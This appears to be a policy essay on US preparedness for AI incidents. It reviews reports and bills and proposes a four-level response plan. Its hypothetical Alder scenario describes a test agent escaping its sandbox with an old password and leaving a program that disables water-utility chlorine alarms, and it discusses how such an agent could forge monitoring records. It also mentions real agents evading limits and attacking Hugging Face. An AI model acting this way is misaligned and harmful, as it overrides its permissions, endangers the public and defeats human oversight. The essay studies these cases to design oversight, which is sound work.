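*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tests the US government's preparedness against three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a company hands much of its AI research to its own AI system, progress speeds up tenfold, and within months nobody there can follow what the system is doing or stop it. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar system, probably with an insider's help, and runs it without safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and a few months later users find a cheap way around the safeguards meant to keep it from helping people make biological weapons.

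They then looked for where a warning would get stuck. Company staff would often see the danger first. Under the federal rules of the time, a developer had to share the results of its safety tests, but not a worrying ability that an engineer noticed by chance during training. This gap grew when President Trump revoked those rules in January 2025.

A warning can reach the government without reaching anyone who can act on it. A junior official may not know whom to call, or may call a superior who cannot see why a model's skill at AI research is a security matter. Companies can also struggle to reach the right person, as when OpenAI reported a breach to a general Australian government inbox.

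Wasil and colleagues think the government should respond to the runaway research case by halting work on the system, securing its weights and convening AI and security experts, all within 48 hours. The government had no plan for doing this. They recommend written plans with triggers and telephone numbers, regular drills, a staffed hotline, and government auditors inside the companies. They also suggest interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly. These interviews would be cheap, and a researcher interviewed in early July 2026 might have mentioned the server outage that OpenAI was treating as a software fault.

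*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, also by Wasil and published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, discusses what officials should do once a test has shown that a model is dangerous. It points to the White House office for pandemic preparedness, which runs drills, sorts out which agency does what and advises the president directly. The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because biologists understand germs far better than anyone understands frontier models and AI threats are more varied.

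### From the first call to the repair

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* goes further than most proposals in describing what should follow an incident report. After receiving the report, due within 24 hours, a government agency would coordinate containment, then investigate with access to the developer's records and the model. It could then order every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to fix the same weakness.

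The paper works through a hypothetical attack in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer cuts off the attacker and calls the agency six hours after discovering the misuse. The agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, investigators begin tracing how the attacker got past the model's filter, and the agency then requires developers to test their own models against similar tricks.

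However, the scheme proposed in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* covers only models already available to the public. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so the scheme would have missed them unless lawmakers had extended it to internal use, which the paper describes as possible in principle.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, identifies a more basic problem. Developers' safety frameworks do not share an approach to escalation, and there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise escalation protocols.

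*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, focuses on who in the government would do the work. It recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the lead agency for AI risks. It also proposes updating the playbooks that the cybersecurity agency CISA uses for incidents, holding regular exercises with companies, and reviewing each incident afterwards. A separate working group, led jointly by two White House bodies, would coordinate policy. This arrangement seems suited to planning, but a plan would still need one person who can give orders at any hour.

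### The structures an AI plan could join

The United States can build on its National Preparedness System, which Wasil and colleagues described in 2024 as a cycle in which officials assess risks, estimate what capabilities they would need, then build, test and revise them. The system covers 32 core capabilities. In the national risk assessment, officials identify which threats would be hardest to manage, what damage they would do and what the country would need to cope. AI was absent from the government's preparedness report, and Wasil and colleagues want it included. Including it would make agencies work out how many people they could send to an AI emergency, without giving any agency new powers.

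The cyber system ranks incidents by severity, on a scale that came with a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41. The scale runs from 0, for an inconsequential event, to 5, for an imminent threat to wide-scale essential services, the stability of the government or American lives. An incident at Level 3 or above counted as significant, and agencies could form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to handle it. The directive made the Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, responsible for pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security for helping the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for supplying intelligence. A president can change these roles without Congress, so anyone drafting an AI plan should first confirm which of them still apply.

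An AI plan could use such a group, but the cyber scale would make a poor trigger because it grades incidents by their expected effect on the country. OpenAI's July 4 outage would probably have scored 0 or 1, although the company's agents had been getting around their limits for weeks.

### Bills that would let someone act on a report

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). As of early December, none of the four was law.

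| Bill | Who could act | What they could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Block a release; issue emergency orders to halt a model | Emergency orders available almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release | Relies on independent organisations for testing |
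| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department regulator | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Only for systems that can cause catastrophic harm |

Power over releases is of limited use in an incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test, so a regulator who could only refuse a release could not have stopped them. An order to halt a model could have applied, if someone had known to issue it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to joining the two parts, because it would also require incident reports and set civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside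 the companies to test models before internal use.

The definition of an incident will matter as much as the power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of FRONTIER, notes that the bill required four kinds of incident to be reported within 72 hours, three of which did not have to involve harm. That is a lower threshold than California's. Even so, the commentary objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

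### An illustrative four-level plan

The author devised the following plan for the United States to show how the parts might fit together. No government has proposed it, and most of its powers would require a new law. As on the cyber scale, a higher number means a more severe incident.

For agents, the plan uses the number of barriers that have failed out of three (permissions, network limits and the monitor). A row applies if any one of its triggers is met.

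| Level | Triggers | Report due | Who leads | Powers | Stand-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, notice | One barrier fails, but the agent touches nothing outside the developer's systems | 72 hours | Developer | CAISI can require the developer to keep evidence | Developer repairs the barrier and repeats the test; CAISI has 14 days to object |
| 2, alert | Two barriers fail; an agent acts on an outside system without permission; a user gets past safeguards and obtains serious help with a weapon or an attack on infrastructure | 4 hours, to CAISI and anyone affected | CAISI's duty officer | Pause tasks of the same kind; send an inspector | Cause known, repair tested, everyone affected informed |
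| 3, emergency | All three barriers fail; an agent or something it left behind is still active outside; an essential service is disrupted; thieves take the weights of a model with dangerous abilities | 1 hour | Secretary of Commerce, with a coordination group | Restrict a model or one of its functions; order data centres to cut off servers | Seven days without activity, confirmed by an outside evaluator |
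| 4, national emergency | Copies of a model are running where nobody can shut them down; essential services fail in several states; someone is building a weapon of mass destruction with a model's help | 15 minutes | President, through the same group | Existing emergency powers; restrictions on several developers at once | President ends it, or it lapses after 30 days unless Congress extends it |

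At Level 3, the duty officer could restrict a model for up to 12 hours, and the secretary could do so for up to 72 hours. Any longer restriction would need a judge's approval.

Six rules apply at every level:

- The clock starts when a monitor raises an alert or a person sees the evidence, whichever is earlier.
- A developer that cannot show that a barrier held must count it as failed.
- The developer sets the first grade. CAISI can change it, but the developer cannot lower it.
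- If an event may reach a higher level, the higher level's deadline applies.
- A record of each agent's actions goes to an independent keeper every few minutes, and the developer cannot edit that copy.
- A report made in good faith carries no penalty if it turns out to be wrong.

The fourth rule comes from China's general emergency plan. The deadlines are guesses, which drills would have to correct.

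### A Friday at Alder

Suppose a developer called Alder is testing an unreleased model overnight. The model has to check billing software in a sealed environment, and it runs out of sample data.

| Time, Friday | Event | Official level |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | The agent uses a password from an old file to reach the internet and enters a server at a firm that supplies control software to small water utilities. Alder's monitor raises an alert | None |
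| 2:24 a.m. | The engineer on call stops the agent | None |
| 6:10 a.m. | The deadline for a Level 2 report passes | None |
| 9:00 a.m. | Alder reports that one barrier failed and the agent touched nothing outside | 1 |
| 9:20 a.m. | CAISI compares the report with the independent record and finds 14 minutes of traffic to the water firm. The duty officer telephones the firm and pauses similar tests at Alder | 2 |
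| 10:45 a.m. | The firm finds a program that the agent left behind to collect data. It is still running and has switched off chlorine alarms at two utilities | 3 |
| 10:55 a.m. | The duty officer bars Alder from running the model as an agent for 12 hours. The coordination group tells the utilities to test their water by hand | 3 |
| 1:30 p.m. | The firm removes the program. The water is safe | 3 |
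| 6:00 p.m. | The secretary extends the order to 72 hours, because Alder cannot yet show that other test runs stayed inside | 3 |

Alder's report was late and understated, but nobody had told an outright lie. A manager reasoned that because the password was inside the test environment, the agent had permission to use it, and assumed that the outside traffic was failed requests. Under the second rule, Alder should have counted both barriers as failed and telephoned by 6:10.

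The independent record revealed the mistake within 20 minutes. Without it, CAISI would have had a Level 1 report, Alder would have been in charge of the response, and the alarms would have stayed off until someone at a utility noticed. If the agent had interfered with the record and left minutes missing, the gap would have counted as a failed monitor, which would also have raised the grade. An agent able to forge a normal-looking record would have defeated this safeguard, leaving only the water firm to detect the problem.

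An honest call at 6:10 would have warned the firm three hours and ten minutes earlier. An automatic link from Alder's monitor to CAISI, like the one between nuclear plants and their regulator, could have saved seven hours.

By Monday evening Alder has shown that its other runs stayed contained, and the secretary's order lapses. The response ends the following Friday, after a week without further incident and a check by an evaluator. Alder is penalized for reporting the agent's escape late and understating it, but not for the escape itself, so the next company in its position has a stronger incentive to report promptly.

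### Acting before the facts are known

The duty officer restricted Alder's model ten minutes after learning of the program, without knowing whether anyone was in danger. The decision was easy because the model had no customers. A model that hospitals and banks use all day would be harder to restrict.

An order is worth giving if *q*, the chance that the emergency is real, is greater than *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of the order and *H* is the harm it would prevent in a real emergency. Suppose that suspending a popular agent for 12 hours costs its users $5 million and would prevent $200 million of harm in a real emergency. The officer should then act if the chance is above 2.5%. If a 72-hour suspension costs $30 million and would prevent the same harm, the chance should be above 15%.

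This favors starting with short orders and extending them as evidence arrives. An officer who always acted at exactly 2.5% would give 39 unnecessary orders for every necessary one, and companies and the public would soon stop taking the orders seriously. The plan limits this problem by restricting one function where possible, such as an agent's ability to act on outside systems, while leaving the rest of the model running. CAISI should also publish how many of its orders proved unnecessary.

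### Who may restrict a model

The Kill Switch Act would give the decision to a cabinet secretary, who must consult two other senior officials. That protects companies from a hasty order, but it could take hours, as the prime minister's declaration did at Fukushima. By contrast, the US aviation regulator already had the authority and staff to close the country's airspace on September 11, 2001, and did so within an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center.

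The argument for a duty officer is speed, but an unelected official could damage a large business, and an administration could use emergency orders against a company it disliked. Short time limits, written reasons and a judge's approval for long restrictions reduce both risks, though a 72-hour order at the wrong moment could still seriously damage a company.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft that limits government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics objected that this would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. A high threshold is reasonable for shutting down a widely used model, but it would be a mistake to apply it to pausing one company's tests, because a pause might prevent a catastrophe.

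### Models that nobody can recall

Alder could stop its model because it held the only copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer achieves very little.

The plan would still have some uses, though it would not stop someone from running the model on their own computers. CAISI could order American data centres to stop running a dangerous version, ask websites to remove it, and warn likely targets. If the model was good at exploiting a particular software flaw, the coordination group could concentrate on getting the flaw repaired. The response would have to end when those defences were in place, because waiting for every copy to disappear would keep the emergency going for ever.

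For models that pose credible national security risks, Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government could forbid developers from publishing the weights, or require them to show first that the risks are acceptably low. If a country does neither, its incident plan will probably work much less well for open models than for closed ones.

### Leaks and lawsuits

A full incident report can be dangerous because it may explain how to get past a model's safeguards. The first call to CAISI should therefore cover only what happened, when, who may be affected and whether it is still going on. Technical details could go separately to a few investigators. But other developers need those details to protect their own models, and indefinite secrecy would repeat Guangdong's mistake with its SARS report. A sensible compromise would be to set a fixed date for sharing the details with them.

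Lawsuits are harder to deal with. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This gives companies a good reason to prevent such actions, but it also makes admitting to one riskier. The plan would let the water firm sue Alder and use the independent record as evidence, but not Alder's report. Since the record exists whether or not Alder reports, Alder would gain very little by staying silent.

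### Events that start abroad

Suppose instead that Alder is a foreign company with no duty to report to CAISI. The first report would come from the water firm, an American data centre or another government. The plan's triggers would still work, because an agent acting on an outside system without permission is a Level 2 event whoever owns the agent. Hugging Face detected its intruder before anyone knew it belonged to OpenAI.

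The powers would work less well because CAISI could cut off servers in the United States but would have to ask the other country to stop the agent. CNAS recommends talking to other countries, including adversaries, about how to respond to AI incidents in real time. A contact point available at all hours, like those under the nuclear notification convention, would be a first step. It would also let a government explain that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack, though the other side might not believe it.

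### Objections to a tiered plan

Many experts doubt that faster reporting would achieve much. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". It adds that for the gravest incidents, even fast detection and response may be inadequate. Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

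These warnings apply most to Level 4, where the plan helps least. They apply less to Levels 1 and 2, which are meant to find weak barriers while the consequences are still small. A government would be misusing the plan if it treated it as a substitute for testing models and protecting their weights.

Another objection is that these powers are untested. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent proposals in California and Congress for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and questions whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. The plan's lower triggers are fairly easy to observe, but whether a user has obtained "serious help" with a weapon is a matter of judgement. Regular drills, in which developers actually suspend an agent and officials practise responding to incomplete reports, would at least show which orders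 could not work.

Companies might prefer a voluntary system, such as the federal reporting hub proposed by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and modeled on existing cybersecurity schemes. It would be cheaper, could start sooner, and could collect near misses from small firms that a law aimed at frontier developers would leave out. But Alder's manager probably would not have volunteered an event that seemed trivial, and a voluntary hub would have had no independent record to check against.

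The plan also gives developers a reason to hide incidents. A Level 2 report can pause a developer's tests, much as a fatal accident stops production at a Chinese mine, and a company racing to finish a model may fear a pause more than a fine. Pausing only tasks of the same kind reduces the disruption, and the independent record makes hiding incidents riskier. If developers still reported suspiciously few Level 2 events compared with the records, CAISI would have to shorten the pauses or check more often.
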